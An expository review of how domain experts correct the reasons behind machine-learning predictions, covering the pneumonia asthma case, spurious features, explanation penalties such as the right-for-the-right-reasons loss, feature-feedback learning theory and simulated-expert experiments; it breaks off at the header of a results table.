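# Expert Knowledge as a Training Signal: How Domain Experts Correct a Model's Reasons and What It Requires of Them

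## Wrong reasons and what an expert can be asked to do

A machine-learning model learns to predict by finding patterns in past cases. People usually supervise it with the answers alone, such as whether a patient died or whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. In supervision by expert knowledge, someone who knows the subject also says what those answers may depend on. A physician might rule out a history of asthma as a reason to predict low risk, and a radiologist might mark a corner of an X-ray as irrelevant to the lungs. Such supervision is needed because a model can score well on every test its makers run and still rely on a pattern that will fail once people act on its predictions.

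The standard example comes from an American research project of the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals; about 11% of the patients had died. One method the project tested produced readable if-then rules. Caruana (2017) recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

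Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. When the researchers raised the rule at the next project meeting, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. They reasoned that asthmatics watch their breathing and seek care sooner, and that hospitals admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment then works so well that they die less often than pneumonia patients in general. The doctors inferred this explanation from how hospitals work, and Caruana describes it as probable. A tool that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that made them look safe.

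The project had a more accurate model than the rule learner. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the datasets a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The researchers assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew how to correct, but they rejected the network because they could not see what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The project therefore used logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but stored it in a single weight that anyone could read and change.

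Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, whose prediction is a sum of separate readable curves, to the same 14,199 patients. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody on the original project had noticed.

### Why test accuracy could not reveal it

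Cooper and colleagues randomly split their records into 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. All the patients in both sets had been in hospital. The asthmatics in the test set had therefore received the same prompt care as those in the training set and had survived as often, so a model that called them low-risk was correct about them. The main measure was the share of patients predicted to survive who then died, and using the asthma pattern improves a model's result on that measure. Caruana (2022) made the same point in slides from a later talk, saying that models achieve high test accuracy by learning patterns of this kind.

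Two different probabilities are in play. From such records a model can estimate

P(death | findings, treated as hospitals treated such patients),

whereas a decision about admission needs

P(death | findings, sent home).

The risks of death in hospital and at home may be similar for a mild case in a healthy adult, but they differ for an asthmatic. More inpatient records of the same sort would only make the estimate of the hospital risk more precise. Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that an inpatient with a very low probability of death would also have a very low one at home, and they called high accuracy a "necessary, but insufficient" condition for a useful tool. A clean test would randomly assign patients to home or hospital, but they rejected this as unethical. They proposed instead to randomise clinicians, some with access to the tool and some without.

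Data on patients treated at home reduce the uncertainty about home treatment but do not remove it. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) had such data in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. Their neural network recommended home treatment for 394 patients, but 132 of these had been in hospital, and how they would have fared at home is unknown. The estimate that the network could save $1.479 billion a year assumes that they would have fared the same at home as in hospital.

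### Features, labels and explanations

A *feature* is one item of a model's input, such as a patient's age, a word in an email or a region of an image. The *label* is the recorded answer for a training case, here "died" or "survived". A *spurious feature* is correlated with the label in the training data, but the correlation does not hold elsewhere. A model has a *wrong reason* when it relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but should not decide it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, formally defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. To apply this definition, somebody must first make the difficult decision of which attributes count as non-predictive, even though they do predict the label in the training data.

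An *explanation* is any display of what a prediction depended on, such as a heatmap over an image, a curve, a rule, or a passage of written reasoning. Some explanations are the model itself or part of it. The asthma rule, for example, was part of what the rule learner used to make predictions, so reading the rule meant reading the model. A *post hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after training, and it may misdescribe the model. LIME, a widely used post hoc method, explains a single prediction by showing the user a local approximation of the model. It generates variants of the input with some components (such as words or image patches) missing and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving extra weight to the variants closest to the original input, and displays the few components that have nonzero weights in the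 linear model.

An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what the model relied on, whether or not it looks sensible. Experts are well placed to judge whether an explanation looks sensible, but their expertise does not tell them whether it is faithful. An unfaithful heatmap can look plausible when the model is relying on a wrong reason, or it can lead a radiologist to correct a fault that the model does not have.

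### Three ways for a feature to be illegitimate

Machine-learning researchers rarely use "spurious correlation" in the statistician's sense of a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that used the causal sense. In 126 papers a correlation was considered spurious because it would not carry over to new data, in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it was harmful and in 53 because a human would not use it (a paper could fall into several categories). Whether a correlation is irrelevant or one a human would not use depends on someone's view of the task. The other three criteria require different knowledge, about what causes what, whether the correlation is stable and whether a model should be allowed to use it.

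A lung physician knows that asthma itself protects nobody, which is what matters when deciding whom to admit. Asthma did help patients survive, but through the intensive care it led to. The physician could not say how widely this pattern holds, because that depends on the admission habits of other hospitals. It may hold very widely, since the records came from 78 hospitals and the habits of one can hardly explain it. A feature can also predict an outcome well without causing it. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights. The moon's phase drives both, so the light at night would predict the tide quite well. Caruana says much the same of asthma. An insurer predicting how many patients will die should use the pattern, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not.

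An expert may know that a feature is irrelevant to a diagnosis without knowing whether it is stable between sites. Bell and Wang retell a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps showed that the model responded to a metal token that technicians lay on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals place it slightly differently, so its position revealed which hospital the image came from, and therefore how common pneumonia was there. Any radiologist can see that a metal token is not a sign of pneumonia, but one who has always worked in the same building may not know whether its position varies between hospitals. A technician who has moved between hospitals might know, as would anyone who could compare images from several of them.

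Ethical or legal grounds can rule out a feature, however well it predicts. The 2005 pneumonia data contained each patient's racial background, employment status and living arrangements. Caruana names race, gender and socioeconomic status as variables whose learned effect people may want to remove before using a model. Race might correlate with the outcome at every hospital in the country, in which case no test of accuracy or stability would flag it. A lung specialist can suggest what lies behind such a correlation but has no particular authority on whether a triage tool may use it, while a hospital's lawyer has some.

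### Noticing, judging and correcting

Whichever objection applies, an expert's knowledge reaches the model only after someone notices that the model relies on the feature, judges whether it should, and expresses that judgment in a form that training can use. In the pneumonia project, different people did these three tasks.

The model builders noticed the problem with the asthma rule themselves. Caruana remarks that nobody needs a background in medicine to question it. They did need a model they could read and some luck in which patterns it showed. The rule learner happened to produce no rules about chest pain, so that pattern went unseen for twenty years.

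Judging the patterns required doctors, who had to know both the disease and how hospitals handle people who have it. Such judgements can stay unsettled for a long time. Caruana and colleagues only suspected that early and aggressive care explained the patterns for chest pain and lung disease, and they wanted further investigation before anyone removed those patterns.

"Asthma should not lower the risk" is a clear medical statement, but it leaves most of the technical choice open. In the logistic regression, the researchers could easily change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or a positive number. The doctors could supply the sign, but estimating the size would require data on asthmatics with pneumonia whom hospitals had sent home, and the records contained none. The neural network had no single weight to change. Caruana and colleagues list the options as retraining without asthmatics,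 deleting the asthma feature, or relabeling every asthmatic as having died, which would treat receiving care as equivalent to dying. These corrections have different effects. Deleting the feature, for instance, makes the model treat an asthmatic like any other patient with the same remaining findings, which is still too optimistic on the doctors' account.

### How the idea developed

The first systems that took in people's reasons were built to save labelling effort. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) worked on active learning, where the model picks the documents a person should label next. They also asked people which words mattered. People identified more than half of the most relevant features, and judging a feature took about a fifth as long as labelling a document. They drew a distinction that later work often needs, between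 a "teacher", who is a real person, and an "oracle", whose answers are close to perfect. In their example, an oracle would pick out the string "ct" as a strong sign that a Reuters article reports company earnings, but a person who does not know that it stands for cents might miss it.

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. For each highlighted phrase they made a copy of the review with the phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. For a positive review with feature vector x, a copy v and the classifier's weights w, the condition is

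w·x − w·v ≥ µ,

where µ sets how large the difference must be. Training may break the condition at a cost. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. One of the authors had marked all the reviews used for training, so the gain shows what a committed annotator with a clear idea of the method can achieve. Highlights of this kind also point only towards good evidence. They push the classifier to use the marked phrases and contain no instruction to ignore anything.

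In both of these systems, people gave reasons without seeing the model's. In the system described in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), the model first explains each prediction, and the user then explains any necessary corrections back to it. According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), users of the email-sorting prototype saw which words the classifier relied on and how heavily, and could directly raise or lower each word's importance. Kulesza and colleagues found that participants understood the system 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently, compared with a traditional learning system. Their design principles include giving faithful explanations, making changes easy to reverse, and always honouring feedback, since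 people who find their corrections ignored may stop giving them. Email sorting was a favourable case because the classifier was simple and users could adjust its weights by hand, which they cannot do in any comparable way with neural networks.

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, extended the exchange to models of any type. In their loop, called explanatory interactive learning, the model shows a prediction with an explanation, a person corrects both, and the model trains again. Teso and Kersting singled out predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. An ordinary label is useless there because the answer is already correct, so the person instead lists the components that the explanation presents as relevant but the person believes are irrelevant. Because the loop accepts any type of model, it has to get its explanations from a post hoc method, LIME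 in their experiments, and any errors that method makes carry over into the corrections.

### What different kinds of study can show

Most of the research that grew out of this work examines one of the expert's tasks and takes the others for granted. Training experiments usually rely on a *simulated expert*, a program that supplies perfect corrections because the researchers planted the spurious feature themselves. The researchers therefore know what the model should ignore and can measure whether it now does, but they don't learn whether a physician would have found the feature. Researchers also plant features to test whether explanations, such as a heatmap or a list of words, reveal them. Experiments with clinicians measure whether the clinicians notice such features, which doesn't require retraining a model.

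In case studies, working experts review models built on real records. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) cites the asthma case as a reason for its approach. The researchers asked 25 clinicians to rate 46 rules from a model that predicts when a child can come off a ventilator, then weakened or removed the rules where the clinicians' ratings differed most from the data. A study like this shows that experts can do the work and roughly how much effort it takes. But nobody planted a fault in the hospital's records, so there is no list of the rules that were really wrong, and the researchers have to rely on indirect evidence such as accuracy at a second hospital. With language models, the expert usually reads written reasoning, which raises the question of faithfulness again because the text may not report what the answer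 depended on.

All of these studies assume that an expert's judgement can supply something that a larger set of labels would not. The pneumonia records are a clear example, since no amount of inpatient data describes an asthmatic treated at home. When the assumption holds in general is a theoretical question.

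## Theory of what expert judgement adds to labels

If two features agree on every training case, labels cannot determine which one a model learns to use. Suppose a program extracts two features from each chest X-ray. x1 is +1 if the lungs look cloudy and −1 if they look clear, and x2 is +1 if the film carries a certain hospital's tag and −1 if it does not. In the training data, all the pneumonia patients have cloudy lungs and a tag, and all the healthy people have neither. The model computes the score w1·x1 + w2·x2 and is trained to give +2 for pneumonia and −2 for health. Because x1 = x2 in every case, any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. A model with weights (2, 0) uses only the lungs and a model with weights (0, 2) uses only the tag, yet they give the same score to every training case and would do so for a million more cases from the same source.

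The labels do not determine the weights, so the choice usually depends on a preference for small weights, which most training methods include to prevent overfitting. Minimising w1² + w2² while the weights add up to 2 gives w1 = w2 = 1. A pneumonia patient at another hospital has x1 = 1 but x2 = −1, so the model's score falls to 0, which does not indicate whether the patient is ill.

Now a radiologist marks the tag as irrelevant, and training adds a penalty of 8·w2². Training then minimises w1² + 9·w2², so the weights become (1.8, 0.2) and the same patient scores 1.6, although no label has changed. The model still relies a little on the tag because the penalty only discourages this, and a heavier penalty would reduce it further.

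The correction fails if the tag has an unmarked copy. Suppose the hospital's scanner also leaves a dark border, x3, which always has the same value as x1 and x2 in training. Minimising w1² + 9·w2² + w3² then gives weights of about (0.95, 0.11, 0.95). Training has moved the weight from the tag to the border, and a pneumonia patient with neither scores about −0.11, on the healthy side. A heavier penalty on the tag cannot fix this. The weights on the lungs and the border are equal and cancel out, leaving a score of −w2, which the penalty can bring closer to 0 but never above it. The expert must therefore mark every proxy. If the radiologist marks the border too, the weights become about (1.64, 0.18, 0.18) and the score rises to 1.27.

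The radiologist could instead say that the lungs are the relevant feature, and training could then divide the penalty on w1 by 9. This gives (1.64, 0.18, 0.18) again, even though the radiologist has noticed neither the tag nor the border. Identifying the right feature therefore offers some protection against proxies that nobody has seen. This protection weakens as the number of proxies grows, and with nine copies of the spurious feature the patient's score returns to 0.

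### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this kind of penalty into a training method for neural networks. A network has no single weight for a hospital tag, so they penalised its *input gradient* instead. For a particular input, such as one X-ray, the input gradient lists how fast the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter while all the others stayed the same. In the linear example, the rate for the tag is w2 for every patient. A neural network's gradient differs from one input to the next, so it gives a separate explanation of each prediction. It is also fast enough to compute at every training step. For a small image of a handwritten digit, Ross and colleagues needed 0.000045 seconds to compute a gradient and 1.54 seconds to compute a LIME explanation.

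The expert supplies a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to case n and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. Here ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model assigns to class k for case n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the term is small when the model assigns the right answers a high probability. The term with λ₁ holds the expert's contribution. It squares the input gradient of the log probabilities wherever the mask is 1 and adds up the results. The last term is weight decay, which favours small parameters θ and caused the even split of the weight in the example. For a linear model with two classes, the gradient for the tag is (1 − 2p)·w2, where p is the predicted probability of pneumonia. The middle term is then a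 multiple of w2², as in the example.

Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features, but even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when a case is clear-cut, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked features because human masks can be imprecise.

Choosing λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, as is usual for such a number, would favour a model that uses the spurious feature. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size.

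They also tested a neural network on data in which two features always agree. In tiny coloured images, one class had four corners of the same colour and three different colours in the middle of the top row, while the other class had neither property. Trained on labels alone, the network learned the corner rule every time. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. Marking 50 images (0.2% of the data) was enough, as long as every training step included some of them.

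### How many labelled cases an expert can save

A separate body of theory asks how much faster a model learns when people give reasons along with labels. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, studied documents made up of topics. Some topics point to a label and others are uninformative, and the learner has to find out which are which. They proved that with labels alone, merely finding an assignment of labels to topics that could have produced the data is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The difficulty disappears if the person who labels a document "politics" also highlights a telling word, such as "filibuster". The algorithm credits the topics to which the word belongs, and gives a topic a label once it has enough credits and a large enough share of them agree. If all the informative topics are equally common, the number of documents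 needed is of the order of

|P| · ln(T·k),

where |P| is the number of informative topics, T the number of all topics and k the number of labels. The work grows with the topics that matter and hardly at all with those that do not.

The proof needs two assumptions about the annotator. Highlights may occasionally be wrong, but they must not repeatedly link a topic to the same wrong label, and the annotator must not systematically avoid any informative topic. Poulis and Dasgupta had five people label 50 newsgroup posts and choose words. In four of the five categories, the chosen words predicted the category better than the other words did (0.98 against 0.74 for Middle East politics). In the for-sale category they predicted it worse (0.63 against 0.76), because some annotators confused advertisements with posts about cars or computer graphics. The assumptions are therefore plausible for familiar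 subjects, though several annotators can violate them at once when a category is confusing. A spurious feature can also satisfy them, so a hospital tag that accompanies pneumonia throughout the data would count as good feedback.

For linear models, Poulis and Dasgupta lowered the penalty on the features that the annotator calls relevant, as in the variant of the example where the radiologist vouches for the lungs. The gap between training error and true error then has a bound proportional to

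√((‖x_o‖²/c + ‖x_R‖²) / n),

where x_R is the relevant part of an input, x_o is the rest, n is the number of labelled cases and c is the factor by which the penalty falls. If irrelevant features make up 99% of ‖x‖² and c is 20, the sum in the inner brackets shrinks by a factor of about 17, and a seventeenth of the cases gives the same bound. This presumes that the annotator has named every feature that the best model uses. The advantage also fades as data accumulate, since with enough labels an ordinary linear classifier learns the same thing unaided.

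#### Feedback on mistakes

Experts may find it easier to say what distinguishes two cases than to list everything relevant to one. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) proposes a protocol in which the teacher gives this kind of distinction. For example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal and cites a horse as a similar case. The teacher replies that it is a fish and names a feature that separates the two, "lives in water". The feature need not separate all fish from all mammals. The protocol assumes that the teacher has in mind m groups of cases, such as land mammals or bony fish. Each group has one label, and for any two groups with different labels, there is a single feature that separates them.

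Under these conditions the learner makes at most m² mistakes, even if there are infinitely many possible features. The algorithm keeps one rule for each group it has met, and each mistake adds one condition to a rule or starts a new rule with one condition. There are at most m rules with at most m conditions each, which gives the limit. In the published NIPS reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer objected that the method seems to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user. After reading the reply, the reviewer still found the learner too passive but accepted that such feedback is not much harder to give than labels.

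A learner given only labels can make infinitely many mistakes on a problem where a learner also given reasons makes at most one. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) shows this with infinite strings of 0s and 1s, where the digit at one unknown position is the label. However many labels the learner has seen, infinitely many positions still agree with all of them, and an adversary can choose strings that force a mistake in every round. With feedback, the learner predicts 0 and cites the all-zero string until its first mistake. The teacher then has to name the deciding position, and the learner makes no further mistakes. This is the problem of the lungs and the tag with infinitely many tags. The expert can solve it with one remark because they know exactly which feature decides the label.

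#### Experts who make mistakes

Experts make mistakes, and some cases, such as the platypus, break their rules. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows up to k such exceptions. Its algorithm acts on a distinguishing feature only after the teacher has named it more often than exceptions alone could explain. With ten groups and five exceptions, it makes at most 375 mistakes if no two exceptions lead the teacher to the same misleading feature, and at most 915 if all five may do so. The limit for a perfect teacher is about 100. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) lowers the limit on mistakes to the order of m² + m·k, where m is the number of groups.

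Bar Oz and colleagues show that errors do more damage in other problems. If the best method makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, then a simple restarting method makes at most (k + 1)·d + k mistakes when k rounds are faulty. They construct problems in which no method can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)·d − k − 2. For d = 10 and k = 5, these limits are 65 and 53. By comparison, when a learner that can succeed from labels alone receives k wrong labels, it makes about k additional mistakes, plus a number that grows only with the square root of k. Reasons carry more information than labels, and in the worst case a wrong reason causes correspondingly more mistakes.

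#### What the sample-size results measure

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, give a bound that covers many kinds of feedback. They treat an expert's judgement as a constraint on the model's explanations, which rules out some of the models that training could otherwise choose. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving aside a small allowance for having checked the constraint on only a sample of cases, the trained model h satisfies

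err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2·Rₙ + 2·√(ln(4/δ) / 2n).

Here h* is the best model that obeys the constraint, and Rₙ measures how well the models the constraint allows could fit random labels. A constraint helps by making Rₙ smaller. For linear models whose inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, knowing the correct direction of the weights to within 30 degrees roughly halves the bound on Rₙ, about as much as quadrupling the number of labels would. If the expert is wrong and the constraint excludes the best model overall, err(h*) rises, and more data cannot lower it.

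This theorem measures error on new cases from the same source as the training data. In the tag example, the model with weights (1, 1) makes no errors on such cases, so by this measure the radiologist cannot improve it. If the tag predicted pneumonia slightly better than the lungs did, forbidding it would make the model score worse. Inputs spread evenly over a sphere also have no correlated features, and so no proxies. The bounds for linear models and topics share this limit. They explain why reasons reduce the number of labels needed, but the case for using reasons against spurious features rests on arguments like the worked example, where the data change after training.

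In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) assume that the expert highlights a part of the image sufficient to explain the label. They argue that penalising wrong reasons, as Ross and colleagues do, does not necessarily teach a model the right ones. Their method alternates between training on the labels and training the network's internal features to resemble those it computes from the highlighted part alone. They trained networks to distinguish drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads, then tested them on bare triangles and circles. With 100 training images, accuracy was 62% from labels alone, 61% with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty and 81% with their own method. Training on labels alone took 1,000 images to reach 85%, while their method reached 89% with 500. They offer no theorem, and their method's advantage disappeared with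 1,000 images when one class made up only a tenth of them.

Ross and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their coloured images. When they marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 using labels alone. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set was large, probably because the remaining rule is harder to learn. An expert who rules out an easy but wrong reason may therefore also have to supply more labels.

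### Where gradients and masks fall short

An input gradient describes what happens when a feature changes slightly, whereas a hospital tag is either there or not. Consider a model with the score

x1 + (3·x2 − x2³)/2.

The part that depends on x2 equals 1 when the tag is present and −1 when it is absent, so this model gives every possible film the same score as the uncorrected model with weights (1, 1). But its gradient for the tag is (3 − 3·x2²)/2, which is 0 in both cases. The expert's penalty is therefore 0 and a gradient heatmap shows no reliance on the tag, yet removing the tag still lowers a pneumonia patient's score from 2 to 0.

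Ordinary training can produce a neural network that satisfies a gradient penalty at the training points but still uses the penalised feature elsewhere. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, trained a small network on points in a plane and penalised its gradient along the vertical axis. The penalty made the boundary between the classes nearly vertical at each training point, but the boundary curved in between, so vertical position still affected predictions. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also proved, for a simpler class of models, that gradient penalties work across the whole input space only if the model is very smooth, which can reduce accuracy.

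Their remedy is to change the masked features during training and still require the right answer. In the example, training would include films of pneumonia patients with the tag removed, and the curved model would fail on them. This constrains the model's behaviour, but it has a weakness when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analysed a linear model with D irrelevant features that match the answer exactly and one relevant feature that matches it with some noise. Even if the expert has marked all D, training with random changes gives the relevant feature a weight of only K/(K + D), where K increases as that feature becomes less noisy. They got their best results by combining such changes with the gradient penalty.

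Ross and colleagues avoided altering the inputs because someone must decide what replaces the masked part, and a grey patch over a tag can still reveal that there was a tag. When a known spurious feature can be removed cleanly, Tao and Shokri consider it simpler and more effective to delete it from the data and train as usual.

#### "Use this differently"

An expert can use a mask to make a model ignore a feature, but not to specify how the model should use it. In the pneumonia data, for example, a mask on asthma could push its effect towards zero but could not make it raise the predicted risk. The loss used by Ross and colleagues also sums the log probabilities of all classes, so a mask cannot allow a region of an X-ray for one diagnosis and forbid it for another. They acknowledge that masks are hard to specify when individual features, such as pixels, mean little, and suggest letting experts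 state whether a feature should count for or against a class.

The constraints of Pukdee and colleagues can express such judgements. A doctor could require that the gradient of predicted risk with respect to asthma be positive, or that it exceed the gradient for some milder condition. This is harder for images, because an observation such as "the heart looks enlarged" does not correspond to any single pixel. Teso and colleagues list methods in which people correct named concepts or rules, which come closer to what an expert would say. These methods need a model that already represents the concept, and the expert has to trust that the name fits what the model computes.

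#### Explanations that change while the behaviour does not

The curved model shows that a model's explanation can look corrected when its behaviour has not changed, since it behaves exactly like the uncorrected model on every film. Training that rewards good explanations can turn the uncorrected model into the curved one, and someone could do this deliberately to hide a model's reliance on the tag.

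Explanations can also shift without any change to the model. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) searches for small changes to an input that alter its explanation as much as possible, and gives examples for LIME and other methods. A network that produced its own explanations, when trained without a special penalty, gave highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations for almost identical inputs. Pukdee and colleagues cite Bilodeau and colleagues, who showed that without further assumptions, common attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model would behave if its input changed.

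One reply is to make the model smoother. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of desirable properties of explanations, concludes that explanations are as stable as the model is. Smoothing rules out sharp bends like those in the curved model, but it reduces accuracy, as Heo and colleagues describe. Another reply is to penalise a different kind of explanation. *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao and colleagues, 2021) replaces input gradients with influence functions, which estimate how changes to the training data would alter the model. Influence functions may describe the model better, but the correction still acts on an explanation.

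Ross and colleagues note that input gradients are necessarily faithful to the model. This holds for the curved model too, since its gradient correctly shows that a tiny change to the tag would have no effect. But the expert wants to know whether the prediction changes when the tag is gone, and the direct way to find out is to remove it.

Explanation scores and ordinary test accuracy cannot replace that check. In *Learning from Exemplary Explanations*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) retrained a chest X-ray classifier to produce better heatmaps. The average share of the relevant region that the heatmaps covered rose from 0.685 to 0.705, while accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. They suggest that the original model may have been relying on spurious regions, in which case the lower accuracy could be a sign of success, or that their example explanations were poorly chosen. Distinguishing between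 these possibilities would require X-rays without the spurious regions, which are easiest to obtain when researchers have added the spurious feature themselves.

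## Training experiments with simulated experts

A common benchmark for simulated experts puts a small grey square in a corner of every training image. The shade depends on the class, so a network can learn to classify images by the shade and ignore the picture. In the test images the shade is random, so a network that relies on it fails. The simulated expert marks the square in each training image.

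### The interactive loop

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, describe the loop that later work follows. The model starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones. In each round it picks an unlabelled case, predicts its label and computes an explanation. A person looks at all three and replies. The model then retrains with the reply added to its training data, and the rounds continue until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

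What the person has to do depends on the outcome:

- **Right for the right reasons.** The prediction and the explanation are both correct, and the person does nothing.
- **Wrong.** The person supplies the correct label, as in ordinary active learning. Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation must be wrong too, but they do not ask the person to correct it.
- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The person lists the components wrongly shown as relevant. If a model correctly detects pneumonia while highlighting a lung and a hospital tag, the list contains the tag.

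### Corrections as new training examples

Teso and Kersting's algorithm, CAIPI, turns each correction into new training examples. For every component on the list, it makes several copies of the case, changes that component in each copy and keeps the label. Heo and colleagues later applied this idea to masked features. In CAIPI, the new value can be random, a fixed alternative, or the value from another training case of the same class. The last option would not help with a tag that appears on every pneumonia film, because each copy would still have a tag.

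For a linear model, the copies work much like a penalty on the tag's weight. A support vector machine looks for the smallest weights that give every training case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With x1 = 1 for cloudy lungs and x2 = 1 for a tag, an ordinary pneumonia film requires only

w1 + w2 ≥ 1,

and the smallest weights that satisfy this are (0.5, 0.5). A copy without the tag adds the requirement

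w1 − w2 ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0), which give the tag zero weight. CAIPI doesn't use the model's internals, so it works with any type of model and explanation.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothing with planted squares. Without corrections, a simple neural network classified 48% of the test images correctly. One altered copy per training image raised this to 82%, and five raised it to 86%, about the same as Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty (85%). The program corrected every training image, so the network did not have to explain its predictions and nobody had to find the square.

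Two further experiments ran the loop with LIME explanations and simulated replies. The first used Ross and colleagues' coloured images, where two rules fit the data equally well. Corrections steered a support vector machine towards the intended rule if its training favoured using few features, but barely affected a version that spreads its weight over many features. In the second, which used newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity, corrections improved the explanations, but an automatic procedure had selected the fifth of the words that counted as relevant. The only people in the study were 17 students, who watched prepared training sessions and made no corrections themselves. When the explanations settled on the right rule, 65% of them believed the system had learned it, compared with 35% when they saw no explanations and 12% when the explanations stayed wrong.

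It also matters which cases are chosen for correction. Active learning usually picks the cases about which the model is least certain, but a spurious feature that predicts the label well makes a model confident. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared picking uncertain cases with picking cases that the network had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. They used 1,830 photographs of men and women, with existing outlines of the person in each photograph in place of a user's feedback. Before any correction, the network's heatmap overlapped with the person by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. With five altered copies per chosen photograph, the overlap fell to 0.23 for the uncertain cases and rose to 0.50 for the confident ones. With fewer copies, the difference was smaller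 but in the same direction.

The network with better focus was less accurate, at 66% compared with 75% for the uncorrected network. Two of the 22 settings that Satriani and colleagues tried gave higher accuracy than the uncorrected network, each by less than one percentage point. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so background clues were still useful for classifying them. The outlines also included clothing, so this feedback could not reduce the network's use of clothes to predict gender.

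### Penalties on different explanations

The other family of methods adds a penalty to the training loss instead of changing the data, as Ross and colleagues did with input gradients. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares CAIPI, which uses altered copies of the data, with five of these penalty methods. The five differ mainly in the kind of explanation the penalty applies to.

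One variant replaces input gradients with GradCAM, a widely used heatmap. GradCAM weights each pattern that a network detects in its last convolutional layer by how strongly the output depends on it, adds up the weighted patterns and keeps only the positive values. The result is coarser than a map of single pixels, and the method works only with convolutional networks. Right for Better Reasons penalises influence functions, which require second derivatives. Friedrich and colleagues found this method slow and hard to tune, and had to cap the loss to keep training stable.

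At each layer of the network, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP) separates the contribution of the marked region from that of the rest of the image. It then penalises the region's contribution to the output. Unlike an input gradient, CDEP measures the effect of the region as a whole.

In Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), the expert's mask marks the region that the model should use instead of the region it should ignore. Training rewards a heatmap that resembles the mask, but the loss does not explicitly penalize use of the spurious feature.

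Friedrich and colleagues consider wrong reasons easier to identify than right ones, since the irrelevant part of an image is usually much larger than the relevant part. Tao and Shokri consider right reasons easier to identify, because an expert who names the right reason does not have to list every mistake a model might make.

### Results with planted squares

Friedrich and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, both with planted squares. They also trained a larger network on photographs of skin lesions. Some of the original photographs show a coloured patch beside the lesion, and the researchers removed those images from the test set. The scores date from 2022 and are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

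| Training method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
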